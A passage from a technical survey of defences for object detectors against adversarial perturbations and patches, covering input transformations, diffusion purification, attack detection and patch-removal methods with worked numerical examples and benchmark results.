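PBCAT caused little measured loss of accuracy on clean images. Faster R-CNN scored 95.4 with PBCAT and 96.2 without a defence on photographs from the Inria Person dataset, and on computer-rendered people its score rose from 86.4 to 92.5 with PBCAT. Both tests score only people, which hides some of the loss. The whole-image recipe with a robust backbone lowered Faster R-CNN's clean accuracy on MS-COCO by about 13 points, yet a detector trained that way scored 95.9 on the Inria photographs. PBCAT's loss of 0.8 points therefore doesn't show how much accuracy it would lose across many classes. PBCAT also took longer to train on eight graphics cards, at 44 hours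 compared with 34 for whole-image training, and for FCOS it took 38 hours compared with 26. Li and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to selecting the patch locations on the main processor, and expect that moving this step to the graphics cards would shorten it.

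## How input transformations work and which attacks they blunt

An input transformation changes the image before it reaches the detector, whereas adversarial training changes the detector so that it performs better on attacked images. If f is the detector, x is the image and T is a processing step such as compression, the system computes f(T(x)) instead of f(x). A developer can add T to a finished detector without retraining it, although retraining on transformed images often helps.

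A useful transformation has to meet two conditions:

1. T(x + δ) is close to T(x), so little of the attack is left.
2. The detector works about as well on T(x) as on x.

An input transformation must remove the attacker's change and preserve the objects in the image. Either is easy to do alone. For example, replacing every image with a grey rectangle removes all attacks, but it also removes all objects. To do both, the transformation must exploit some difference between the attacker's change and the normal content of photographs, so each transformation relies on an assumption about what attacks look like.

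An input transformation applies the same processing to every image without checking for an attack, so it cannot raise a false alarm, but it alters every clean image. Patch removal looks for suspicious areas first and masks or repaints only those.

### Rounding pixels and frequencies

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five transformations on image classifiers, and researchers have since tried several of them on detectors. The simplest is bit-depth reduction, which rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. Guo and colleagues kept 3 bits per value, which gives eight levels instead of 256. If the levels are evenly spaced, they are 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. The table shows the effect on three pixels.

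| Change to the pixel | Clean value | Attacked value | Clean, rounded | Attacked, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint perturbation | 100 | 108 | 109 | 109 |
| Faint perturbation | 120 | 128 | 109 | 146 |
| Patch | 120 | 255 | 109 | 255 |

Rounding erases the attack on the pixel that started at 100. On the pixel that started at 120, it turns a shift of 8 levels into one of 37, because the attack pushed the value past a rounding threshold. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 8 crosses a threshold in about 22 per cent of pixels and grows to about 4.5 times its size there, so rounding leaves the average shift at 8. It helps by breaking up the pattern the attacker optimised and erasing the perturbation in smooth areas where no value is near a threshold. It assumes that the attack consists of small shifts and needs its exact pattern to work.

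JPEG compression rounds the strengths of patterns in the image instead of pixel values. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, which measure the strength of patterns ranging from broad shading to fine stripes. It then rounds each number to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for fine stripes because people hardly notice when they are missing.

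Suppose an attack moves every pixel in a block by 8 levels in a noise-like pattern, which changes each of the 64 numbers by about 8. If the clean value for a fine stripe is 5 and the step is 50, the attacked value of 13 rounds to 0, just as 5 does, so rounding removes the attack. For broad shading, the step might be only 12. Then 5 rounds to 0 but 13 rounds to 12, so the attack survives. A patch of black and white pixels changes each number by about 127, so 5 becomes about 132, which rounds to 150 instead of 0 even with a step of 50.

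Using JPEG as a defence thus assumes that an attack consists of faint, fine detail that the detector does not need. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), a study of programs that recognise AI-generated images, describes a more elaborate defence based on a similar assumption, which treats adversarial noise as high-frequency artefacts outside the range of natural images. But the usual budget limits only the size of each pixel's change, so an attacker can use broad patterns. Winter and colleagues note that JPEG may weaken perturbations incidentally but is not a complete defence on its own.

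### Resizing, cropping and the AFOG attack

Resizing computes each new pixel from several old ones. If an attack changes two neighbouring pixels by +8 and −8, shrinking the image averages those changes to zero, but two changes of +8 average to 8. Cropping an image and enlarging the crop also moves the perturbation. Both methods rely on the attack being sensitive to the exact scale and position of its pattern.

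Guo and colleagues took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224 by 224 image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the classifier's predictions. The attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. The averaged predictions were correct for 40 to 60 per cent of attacked images, compared with a ceiling of 76 per cent on clean ones. This method is harder to use with a detector because each crop shows only some of the objects and cuts through others, so the system would have to map the boxes back to the original image's coordinates and merge them.

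The clearest example of resizing weakening an attack on a detector was accidental and involved AFOG, a faint whole-image attack that Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. AFOG learns both a perturbation and a map that strengthens the perturbation where the detector is most sensitive and weakens it elsewhere. With ten steps and a budget of 8/255, it reduced DETR's mAP, averaged over strict overlap thresholds, from 42.1 to 4.1 on MS-COCO.

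The resizing result mentioned earlier was for the AFOG attack. Winter and colleagues tested it on PASCAL VOC with a larger budget of 30 levels, and returning the attacked images to their original dimensions raised DETR's mAP from 13.23 to 66.56. DETR scored 80.3 on clean images, so resizing recovered about four fifths of the loss. AFOG resizes each image before perturbing it. If it had enlarged a photograph from 500 by 375 pixels to 1,067 by 800, shrinking the photograph again would have merged between four and five attacked pixels into each original one, and many shifts would have cancelled out.

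Winter and colleagues saw this as a weakness of AFOG and left it out of the benchmark. OSFD, by contrast, optimises its perturbation on randomly resized and blurred copies of the image. In the same benchmark, OSFD images computed on Faster R-CNN cut DETR's mAP by 93.4 per cent. This result measures transfer between detectors rather than resistance to resizing, but it shows that faint perturbations need not be fragile. AFOG is also no longer the strongest attack on transformer detectors. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) presents an attack that directly disrupts how the detector's encoder relates parts of the image. At the same budget, the attack hides objects that AFOG leaves detectable.

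### Why patches are harder to erase

A transformation can reliably remove only changes that are weaker than the image content it preserves. A perturbation of 8 levels is fainter than most object outlines, so moderate rounding or smoothing can damage the attack more than the objects. A patch, however, may use the full range from black to white and contain shapes as large and bold as a real object's. Any blur strong enough to remove such a patch would also remove a stop sign of the same size.

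Printed patches are also more likely to withstand JPEG compression, even if the attacker never considered it. Attackers make them using simulated camera conditions and smoothness penalties, which favour patterns that survive a loss of fine detail.

In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained a patch to make it rely more on broad patterns. When software pastes a patch onto a small person in an image, it has to shrink the patch, which removes fine detail much as JPEG does. They therefore converted the patch into frequencies during the first seven rounds of training and learned a weight for each frequency. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv3 missed. Without a patch, it missed 17.8 per cent.

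| Patch | All people | Small people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary, after JPEG | 83.6 | 71.1 |
| Frequency-aware | 93.7 | 87.2 |
| Frequency-aware, after JPEG | 88.0 | 77.7 |

JPEG compression reduced the success of the frequency-aware patch by less than 6 points, and even the ordinary patch lost less than 8. This is limited evidence about JPEG as a defence, because Lei and colleagues compressed only the patch before placing it, whereas a defender would compress the whole photograph. Their four compressed scores for the frequency-aware patch also match, to within 0.01, the scores they report for a different version of the patch without compression. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set may be a copying error. The result for the ordinary patch does not have this problem, and it also shows only a small drop.

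JPEG did much better in *Segment and Complete* by Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021). They placed a square patch at a random position in each image and optimised it for that image in 200 steps, without regard to any defence. They tested Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO and on xView, a collection of overhead images. Besides JPEG, they tried spatial smoothing, which recalculates each pixel from the 3 by 3 square around it, and local gradient smoothing (LGS), explained below. The scores are mAP:

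| Transformation | MS-COCO, 75 × 75 patch | MS-COCO, 125 × 125 patch | xView, 75 × 75 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| JPEG | 39.7 | 33.3 | 17.8 |
| Spatial smoothing | 40.4 | 34.3 | 14.2 |
| LGS | 36.8 | 32.8 | 10.9 |
| None, no attack | 49.0 | 49.0 | 27.2 |

On MS-COCO, all three transformations recovered more than half of the loss, which seems to contradict the claim that patches are hard to erase. This is probably because the attacker optimised each patch for one image and one position. Such a patch can depend on exact pixel values, as a faint perturbation does, and a slight blur then spoils it. Most of the gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues accounted for the transformation while optimising the patches.

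### Smoothing only the busy areas, and adding a frame

Local gradients smoothing (LGS) was designed to defend against adversarial patches. Its "gradient" is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the gradient of a loss. LGS measures this change across the image, selects blocks where steep changes are concentrated, and darkens their pixels by multiplying each by 1 − λg, where g is the local gradient on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets the strength. With λ = 2.3 and g = 0.3, the factor is 0.31, so a pixel value of 200 becomes 62.

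LGS is based on the assumption that a patch is a concentrated area of high-frequency noise. It resembles patch removal because it treats some areas of an image differently from others, and Liu and colleagues group it with methods that detect and remove patches. It fits better among transformations because it applies one fixed rule to every image without judging whether there is a patch. A hedge or a brick wall may also trigger the rule, and the rule may miss a smooth or naturalistic patch.

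The universal defence frame (UDF) surrounds the image with a border of fixed pixels instead of removing anything from it. The developer trains the border to counteract patches by lowering the detector's loss on attacked images, the opposite of how an adversarial patch is trained. Like a patch, the border can affect how objects elsewhere in the image are detected, because detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it. UDF relies on the assumption that one fixed signal can offset many different patches, including patches not used in its training.

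In *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, Mu (2024) compared UDF, LGS and JPEG on a small YOLOv5 detector trained on driving videos. Mu optimised one patch to hide objects in any image, at varying positions and sizes, and then moved it smoothly through 100 videos while changing its size. On a scale of 0 to 100, the detector's mAP was 46 on clean videos and 22 on attacked ones. LGS raised the mAP on attacked videos to 30 and JPEG raised it to 23, while UDF lowered it to 20.

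JPEG therefore recovered 1 of the 24 lost points, even though Mu compressed the images more heavily than Liu and colleagues did. The two studies used different detectors and data, so how the patches were made may not explain the whole difference. Still, we would expect this result if optimising a patch for many positions and sizes also makes it resistant to compression. UDF's failure is weaker evidence because it comes from one small study with one patch, and a frame trained on similar patches might do better.

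### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

A defence can replace the attacked image with a similar new one instead of filtering it. Guo and colleagues tried a simple version called image quilting, which replaces each small square of the image with a similar one from a database of a million 5-by-5-pixel squares taken from clean photographs. No pixel in the result comes from the attacker, although the attacker can still influence which squares the program selects.

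An autoencoder learns to rebuild an image, using an encoder to compress it into a smaller set of features and a decoder to reconstruct it from them. If the developer trains both on clean photographs, the features should represent normal content but not an unfamiliar perturbation. The defence assumes that attacked images differ from the training photographs in ways the features cannot represent.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a very small autoencoder in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*. Its encoder has one layer of filters and halves the resolution, and they trained the autoencoder on 18,135 clean images of vehicles. The attack added Perlin noise, a smooth, natural-looking, formula-generated pattern, with a maximum strength of 30. It reduced YOLOv5's mAP at an overlap of 0.5 from 48.6 to 27.8, and the autoencoder raised it to 30.8,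 recovering about a seventh of the loss.

This was an easy test in one respect, because Song and colleagues did not use the detector's gradients to optimise the noise. They suggest that a deeper network might do better. The defence may also have been poorly suited to the broad noise pattern, because halving the resolution removes fine detail and Perlin noise with a long period has little of it.

The training goal is another possible weakness. Song and colleagues minimised the average squared difference between original and reconstructed pixels, so a faint remnant of an attack counts as a small error. Yet a detector can amplify that remnant from layer to layer until it changes the output. Song and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers that addressed this by comparing the network's internal features for the original and reconstructed images instead of their pixels.

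*Preprocessing-based Adversarial Defense for Object Detection via Feature Filtration* (2024) also changes the training, using both attacked and clean images. A second network, the critic, trains the encoder to make the features of both kinds of image indistinguishable, and the decoder then reconstructs a clean image from them. The critic is used only during training, so the finished system still processes all images the same way. The paper reports much better robustness to unseen attacks on PASCAL VOC for several detectors. However, the encoder learns what to discard by training on particular attacks, so the defense, like adversarial training, depends on new attacks disturbing the features in a similar way.

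### Regenerating the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise in many small steps. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the attacked image and then uses such a model to remove it, in the hope that the attack disappears with the noise. After t steps of adding noise, the image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n,

where n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. *DBLP* (2025) identifies the assumption on which most of these methods rely: after enough noise, attacked and clean images have nearly the same distribution. A model trained only on clean images can then restore either kind.

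Diffusion purification works better against faint perturbations than against patches, because noise that hides a faint perturbation can leave a patch visible. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, on which a shift of 8 levels is 0.063. At ᾱ_t = 0.9, that shift shrinks to 0.06, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as much. A patch that changes a pixel from 120 to 255 shifts it by 1.06, which shrinks only to 1.00. This is still three times the noise, so the patch remains plainly visible. Hiding the patch as well as the faint perturbation would require lowering ᾱ_t to about 0.03. The rest of the image would then have less than a fifth of its original contrast, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.98, and most of the objects would be lost along with the patch.

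Even a faint perturbation may not vanish completely, because a pattern spread over thousands of pixels can leave a trace that is invisible in any single pixel. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods have limited robustness because they add too little noise. Their method adds more noise and applies a correction during the process to keep the result close to the original image.

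*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that existing purification methods work poorly against unrestricted adversarial examples, which are made without the usual limit on pixel changes. Patches are attacks of this kind, so the finding agrees with the calculation. The good results against faint perturbations may also be too optimistic. *FlowPure* (2025) reports that researchers have often overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification, as stronger adaptive attacks have since shown.

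Most of this research protects classifiers. Its results do not carry over directly to detectors, which need more of the image to survive.

### Why detectors suffer more from lost detail

A classifier can often name the main subject of a heavily blurred photograph from overall shape and colour alone. A detector also has to find the small objects in the background and place a box around each one. Guo and colleagues tested a smoothing method that keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the rest with as little variation as possible. They noted that the method changes textured areas of the image, but expected little harm because no adversary had designed those changes. For a detector, the affected areas include the outlines that determine where a box should end.

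Suppose blurring moves a predicted box sideways by 3 pixels. If the object is 100 by 100 pixels, the IoU is 9,700 / 10,300 = 0.94, and the error hardly matters. If the object is 20 by 20, the IoU is 340 / 460 = 0.74, which fails a strict threshold of 0.75. A shift of 7 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.87 for the large object and 0.48 for the small one, so the small object's box fails even the usual threshold of 0.5.

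Song and colleagues' autoencoder raised mAP under attack from 27.8 to 30.8 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, but lowered it from 16.8 to 16.0 at a threshold of 0.75. The detector found slightly more vehicles but placed fewer boxes precisely. They attribute the drop at the stricter threshold to fine detail lost in reconstruction.

Small objects probably also help explain why input transformations recovered less of the lost mAP on xView than on MS-COCO in tests by Liu and colleagues, since vehicles and buildings seen from above often cover few pixels. With a patch of 75 by 75 pixels, spatial smoothing recovered 71 per cent of the lost mAP on MS-COCO but only 35 per cent on xView. The figures were 58 and 19 per cent for LGS, and 68 and 53 per cent for JPEG. All three transformations also lowered clean accuracy by a larger proportion on xView. Other differences between the datasets may contribute,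 such as how many objects a patch of fixed size covers.

Regenerating an image may also remove small objects, because a diffusion model fills in what is plausible, and a street without a distant cyclist is as plausible as a street with one. *DBLP* lists loss of detail and slowness as main limitations of existing diffusion methods. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, purification largely failed to protect programs that recognise AI-generated images, because it erased the subtle traces they depend on. Those programs judge whole images rather than look for objects, but a detector searching for an object a few pixels wide depends on similarly fragile information.

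## How attacked images and patches are detected

Unlike an input transformation, adversarial detection looks for signs of an attack and acts only if it finds them. It can involve three jobs, and a defence may do one or more of them:

- **Flagging** gives a single answer for the whole image, attacked or not. The system can then refuse to use the image or alert a person.
- **Locating** marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch.
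- **Removing** masks or repaints those pixels, so that the detector can still work on the rest of the image.

An access gate can refuse a suspicious image and call a guard, but a moving car has to keep using its camera, so its software must remove the patch and carry on. A perturbation that covers the whole image leaves no untouched area to keep, so a defence can only flag it. A defence can also flag a patch attack without locating the patch, as DetectorGuard, a certified defence, does when it raises an alarm about hidden objects.

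### Comparing outputs before and after a transformation

Input transformations rely on the fact that a slight change to an image can undo many attacks. This also helps with detection. If a slight change greatly alters the detector's output, the image may have been attacked, because the output for a clean photograph usually stays almost the same.

Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, built such a test for image classifiers. It runs the classifier on the image, compresses the image lightly with JPEG, runs the classifier again and compares the two sets of class probabilities, p and q. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

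D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero when p and q are identical. D(p, q) and D(q, p) usually differ, so the test takes the smaller one and flags the image if it reaches a threshold. Suppose there are two classes and compression changes the probabilities for a clean image from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.88 and 0.12. The divergence is 0.002. If compression changes those for an attacked image from 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.70 and 0.30, it is 0.53, and any threshold between the two values separates the images.

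An image that passes the test goes to the classifier uncompressed, so only false alarms harm clean images. However, the developer chooses the threshold using examples of attacked images, so the threshold depends on known attacks.

The test also works much better against some attacks than others. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Kantaros and colleagues measured how often a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The figure was 96 per cent for an attack that searches for a very small change, but 57 per cent for single-step FGSM when it was allowed large changes. This is probably because the smallest change that works only just fools the classifier, so light compression can reverse it more easily than a larger change. They considered only faint perturbations, not stickers, and printed patches often survive compression.

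With an object detector, the system would have to compare two lists of boxes instead of two sets of probabilities. A pedestrian that appears only after compression suggests a vanishing attack. But compression may also raise a faint object's confidence from 0.49 to 0.51 in a clean image, and if the detector discards boxes below 0.5, that object will also appear only after compression.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a test for object detectors that adds the defender's own patches to the image, then checks the detector's output for signs of an adversarial patch. Some defensive patches, called canaries, probe for an attack, and others, called woodpeckers, counteract it. The system varies the pattern of these patches at random because the attacker is assumed to have a copy of every one.

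### Checking whether objects fit their context

Another way to flag an attack is to look for objects that don't belong together. SCEME, a method from 2020, does this for detectors that use region proposals. For each proposed object, it collects features that describe the object's relation to the other objects, the background and the scene as a whole. A separate autoencoder for each class learns to reconstruct that class's features from clean images. When the detector predicts a class, SCEME runs that class's autoencoder and flags the object if the reconstruction error is large.

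Suppose an attack makes a detector label a stop sign as an umbrella. The autoencoder for umbrellas has learned mostly from scenes with people and beaches, so it poorly reconstructs the features of a sign beside a junction, which signals a possible attack. This check is less useful when an image has little context, such as one object on a plain background. An attacker can also try to evade it by choosing a wrong label that fits the scene, such as "bus" for a lorry.

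### Why refusing is nearly as hard as answering

A system that flags attacks can refuse a suspicious image instead of working out what it shows, as robust classification requires. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, the option to refuse at most doubles the size of the attack a system can withstand.

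Let F be a classifier that may refuse. Suppose that on an image x with label y, F gives the correct answer y, and on every image within distance ε of x it either answers y or refuses. From F, build a classifier G that never has to refuse images near x:

1. Run F on the input x̂. If F answers, return its answer.
2. If F refuses, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that F does not refuse, and return F's answer for that image.

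Then G is correct on every x̂ within ε/2 of x. If F answers on x̂, the answer is y, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If F refuses, the search must succeed, because the clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and F does not refuse it. The search may find a different image x′, but

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so F's answer for x′ is also y. This completes the proof.

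A system that either classifies an image correctly or refuses to classify it within a budget of 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is correct within 4/255. The search makes this classifier far too slow to use, but the classifier needs no additional training data. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

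The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust within ε/2, one can build a system that refuses an input whenever some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacked image is within ε of x, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint y, so the system either answers y or refuses. The system has lower clean accuracy because it also refuses clean images near a decision boundary.

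The theorem can be used to check claims about flagging methods. Tramèr reviewed 14 published defences for classifiers and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One claim was 75 per cent accuracy, with refusal, at a total budget of 2.9 on CIFAR-10. That implies a slow classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best known result was 30 per cent. The claims could still be true, because slow classifiers might be more robust. But Tramèr cites evidence that robustness is limited more by data than by computing time, and most of the 14 defences had been tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

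Results from certified defences closely match the theorem. One certified classifier reached 39 per cent robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified classifier that can refuse to classify an input reached 37 per cent at 8/255.

Two of the proof's premises usually fail for object detectors. One is that the system handles the clean image correctly. A classifier needs only one correct label for this, but a detector would need a correct box for every object and no false boxes, which is rare in a crowded photograph. The proof doesn't depend on the answer being a single label, so a similar result would hold for images on which the detector makes no mistakes. We could infer little about mAP from that result, because mAP gives credit for partly correct lists of boxes and ranks boxes across the whole test set.

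The other premise is that distances add up, as in the inequality above. Tramèr points out that patch size, measured as a number of contiguous pixels, does not have this property. Suppose one patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers the top left corner of a 400 by 400 image, and a second covers the bottom right corner. Each patch changes a square of 2,500 pixels, but the smallest square that contains both is the whole image, or 160,000 pixels. Counting changed pixels wherever they lie would give a proper distance, but the theorem would then apply only to defences that withstand scattered changes, which patch defences are not claimed to do.

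Patch removal also has a harder job than refusal, because after masking the suspect area the system still has to return correct boxes.

### Learning what patches look like

The most direct way to locate a patch is to train a network on examples. SAC (short for "segment and complete"), the defence that Liu and colleagues tested against JPEG and smoothing, works in four steps:

1. **Segment.** A U-Net, a network that outputs one value per pixel, estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to a patch. The developer first trains it on attacked images made in advance, 55,000 of them for each dataset. Pixels above 0.5 form the initial mask.
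2. **Harden.** The developer then attacks the U-Net itself with patches designed to escape it, and trains it on those. This needs no labelled objects, because the developer knows where each patch is. It also does not involve the object detector, so the same U-Net can protect several detectors.
3. **Complete the shape.** An attacker may still hide part of a patch from the U-Net. If patches are square, the algorithm can fill in the missing part. It compares the initial mask with every possible square of several sizes, and covers all the squares that match it closely enough.
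4. **Remove.** The system paints the covered pixels black and passes the image to the detector.

In the third step, the mismatch is the number of pixels on which the mask and the square disagree, divided by the area of the square. Suppose the true patch measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the U-Net marks 8,000 of its 10,000 pixels and 500 pixels elsewhere. The mismatch is (2,000 + 500) / 10,000 = 0.25. The algorithm first permits a mismatch γ of up to 0.1. No square qualifies, so it raises γ to 0.37, and the true square then does. If the missed pixels are evenly spread, squares shifted sideways by up to 7 pixels also qualify, so the final mask covers the whole patch and a narrow margin around it. If the U-Net marks nothing, every square has a mismatch of 1, which is above the highest γ the algorithm tries, so it concludes that there is no patch.

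Liu and colleagues prove that for a fixed γ, the final mask covers the entire patch whenever the true square's mismatch is at most γ. The guarantee doesn't extend to the detector's output. It also doesn't fully hold when the algorithm raises γ during its search, because the search stops at the first value that produces a mask. If a wrong square matches the U-Net's output better than the true one, the algorithm may cover the wrong square and stop.

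To see what each step contributed, Liu and colleagues attacked the detector and the defence together with patches of 100 by 100 pixels on MS-COCO. mAP was 14.4 without a defence, 18.7 with a U-Net trained only on ready-made attacks, 40.5 after hardening, and 44.0 with shape completion. Hardening, which trains the U-Net on attacks against itself, thus gave most of the protection. When the shape of the patch is unknown, SAC combines the initial mask with the completed one. This also protected well against rectangles, circles and ellipses, although Liu and colleagues had trained SAC on squares.

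In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) built Ad-YOLO by adding a "patch" class to the last layer of YOLOv2, so it needs no separate network to detect patches. For a detector with n original classes, this increases the output for each candidate box from n + 5 numbers to n + 6. They trained it on clean photographs and on photographs of people wearing any of 160 adversarial patches. To vary the patches, they attacked a detector, retrained it on the results, and repeated this for three rounds.

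Ad-YOLO reports both the person and the patch, and leaves the patch in the image. On attacked test photographs with new patches, its average precision for the patch class was 83.9. Finding the patch doesn't by itself help the detector find the person, so its protection against the attack must come from training on attacked photographs in which the person is still labelled, a form of adversarial training.

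NAPGuard is a separate model that detects only patches, particularly naturalistic ones. During training it emphasises the features that make a patch harmful, and when it runs it suppresses those that make a patch look natural. It marks patches with boxes, so it can't trace an irregular outline exactly.

SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard all depend on the patches in their training data, and they may miss unfamiliar ones.

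### Looking for general properties of patches

Some methods detect patches using a rule about how they differ from the rest of the image, instead of learning from examples. Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. Entropy ranges from 0 bits, when every pixel in a window has the same value, to 8 bits, when all 256 values are equally common. Jedi marks windows above a threshold, uses an autoencoder to complete the shape of the patch, and repaints the area from the surrounding pixels. Leaves and gravel also have high entropy, so the threshold has to separate them from patches. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *PAD* that setting the threshold requires knowing the entropy of both clean images and patches in advance.

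Zmask examines the features inside the detector instead of the pixels. A patch has to influence the output strongly from a small area, so it tends to produce unusually large feature values. Zmask converts each value to a z-score, which is its distance from the normal average in standard deviations. If a feature averages 2 on clean images with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6 has a z-score of 8. Zmask then masks the pixels responsible for values with high z-scores.

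PAD combines two properties. The first is semantic independence, meaning that the surroundings of a patch reveal nothing about its content. The second is a difference in image quality, because the patch and the photograph usually come from different sources. PAD needs no training on patches, and works as follows:

1. **Compare neighbouring windows.** PAD slides a window over the image and computes its mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right. Mutual information is I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A) is the entropy of window A and H(A|B) is what remains of it once B is known. The average over the four neighbours gives a heat map.
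2. **Recompress.** PAD saves the image again as a JPEG at several quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. Areas that were originally compressed differently change by different amounts, which gives a second heat map.
3. **Combine and clean up.** PAD scales both maps to the same range, averages them and keeps the hottest fifth of the image. It then deletes isolated specks and fills small holes.
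4. **Find the outline.** The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that divides an image into regions, supplies precise edges. PAD selects each region if more than half of it is hot. A region of 2,000 pixels with 1,300 hot ones qualifies.
5. **Remove.** PAD paints the selected regions black.

A clean image also has a hottest fifth of pixels, but Jing and colleagues say these are usually scattered, so the clean-up deletes them.

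The published description of PAD does not explain why the first step treats high mutual information as suspicious, when a patch that is independent of its surroundings should have low mutual information with them. The description may omit a step that inverts the map, or the map may partly measure entropy. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either window, so a plain window always scores low, while a busy one can score high. If the map does partly measure entropy, PAD would resemble Jedi more than its description suggests.

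When Jing and colleagues pasted patches into images digitally, the recompression map was usually more useful than the mutual information map. With YOLOv8n and one naturalistic patch, mAP was 74.0 with the mutual information map alone, 82.2 with the recompression map alone and 81.5 with both. For printed patches, they report that the mutual information map was more useful. A camera captures a printed patch together with its surroundings and compresses both in the same way, so the difference in quality between them shrinks.

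*AntiStyler*, presented at CVPR 2026, masks pixels whose style is "random", a property it associates with attacks, and uses spatial filters to clean up the mask.

### Looking for departures from clean images

Instead of describing patches, a defence can model clean images and treat whatever doesn't fit as suspect. NutNet, from Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, does this with an autoencoder:

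1. **Split.** NutNet cuts the image into small blocks.
2. **Reconstruct.** The autoencoder rebuilds each block. Its training aims to make it good at reconstructing clean blocks and bad at reconstructing anything else.
3. **Compare.** NutNet measures the difference between each block and its reconstruction. If the threshold is 0.05, a block of pavement with an error of 0.01 passes, and a block of adversarial pattern with an error of 0.09 does not.
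4. **Remove.** NutNet paints the suspect areas grey and passes the rest of the image to the detector unchanged.

Unlike the autoencoder denoising described earlier, NutNet uses the reconstruction only to find suspect areas, so a poor reconstruction can be useful. The method assumes that a patch is harder to reconstruct than anything in a clean scene, which may not be true for a smooth patch or an unusual but harmless object.

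DIFFender locates patches with a text-guided diffusion model trained on ordinary images. It uses one text prompt to find areas that look abnormal and another to repaint them. Unlike diffusion purification, it regenerates only those areas.

Finding the area to mask seems to matter more than how a defence fills it. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 benchmark study, compares black, grey and repainted areas for nine defences. Black did better than grey, repainting gave mixed results, and the differences were small overall. Even a perfect repainting can only supply a plausible substitute for what a solid patch covered.

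### Why accurate location is a poor guide to protection

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the defence that locates patches most accurately is often not the one that protects the detector best. Its benchmark dataset, APDE, contains 94,000 images with 94 patches, computed with 13 attacks on 11 detectors.

Zheng and colleagues scored how accurately each defence located the patch by the IoU between the predicted mask and the true patch. NAPGuard had by far the highest IoU, but NutNet, whose IoU was only average, left the fewest successful attacks. Averaged over the detectors, AP50 for people under attacks that hide them was 76.5 with NutNet, 76.1 with PAD and 75.9 with NAPGuard, compared with 30.7 without a defence. The three defences therefore protected about equally well on average, although their masks differed greatly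 in accuracy.

The mismatch is clearer in individual attacks. The table gives mask overlap, as a percentage, and AP50 for people. TC-EGA is a version of the AdvTexture pattern, and GNAP and DM-NAP are naturalistic patches.

| Attack | AP50, no defence | NAPGuard: overlap | NAPGuard: AP50 | NutNet: overlap | NutNet: AP50 | PAD: overlap | PAD: AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 23.9 | 73.6 |
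| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 20.8 | 72.3 | 21.4 | 68.4 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 43.8 | 80.2 | 21.4 | 72.8 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 10.6 | 81.3 | 38.9 | 80.5 | 25.5 | 83.2 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 35.0 | 74.0 | 13.0 | 81.3 | 18.6 | 84.6 |

Against T-SEA and AdvPatch, the defence with the most accurate mask also gave the best protection. Against DM-NAP, NAPGuard had the most accurate mask of the three defences but gave the least protection. Mask overlap is therefore of some use, but it can't rank defences reliably.

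Overlap treats all wrongly masked pixels alike, which explains part of the mismatch. Suppose a patch covers 10,000 pixels and a defence masks all of it along with 20,000 pixels of sky. The overlap is only 10,000 / 30,000 = 33 per cent, but the mask removes nothing the detector needs. If the extra 20,000 pixels cover the person wearing the patch instead, the overlap is the same, but the mask hides the person from the detector. Zheng and colleagues found both kinds of error in PAD. It often masks large areas of background, which lowers its overlap score. In their tests with printed patches, it tended to mistake people for patches, and many other defences overtook it.

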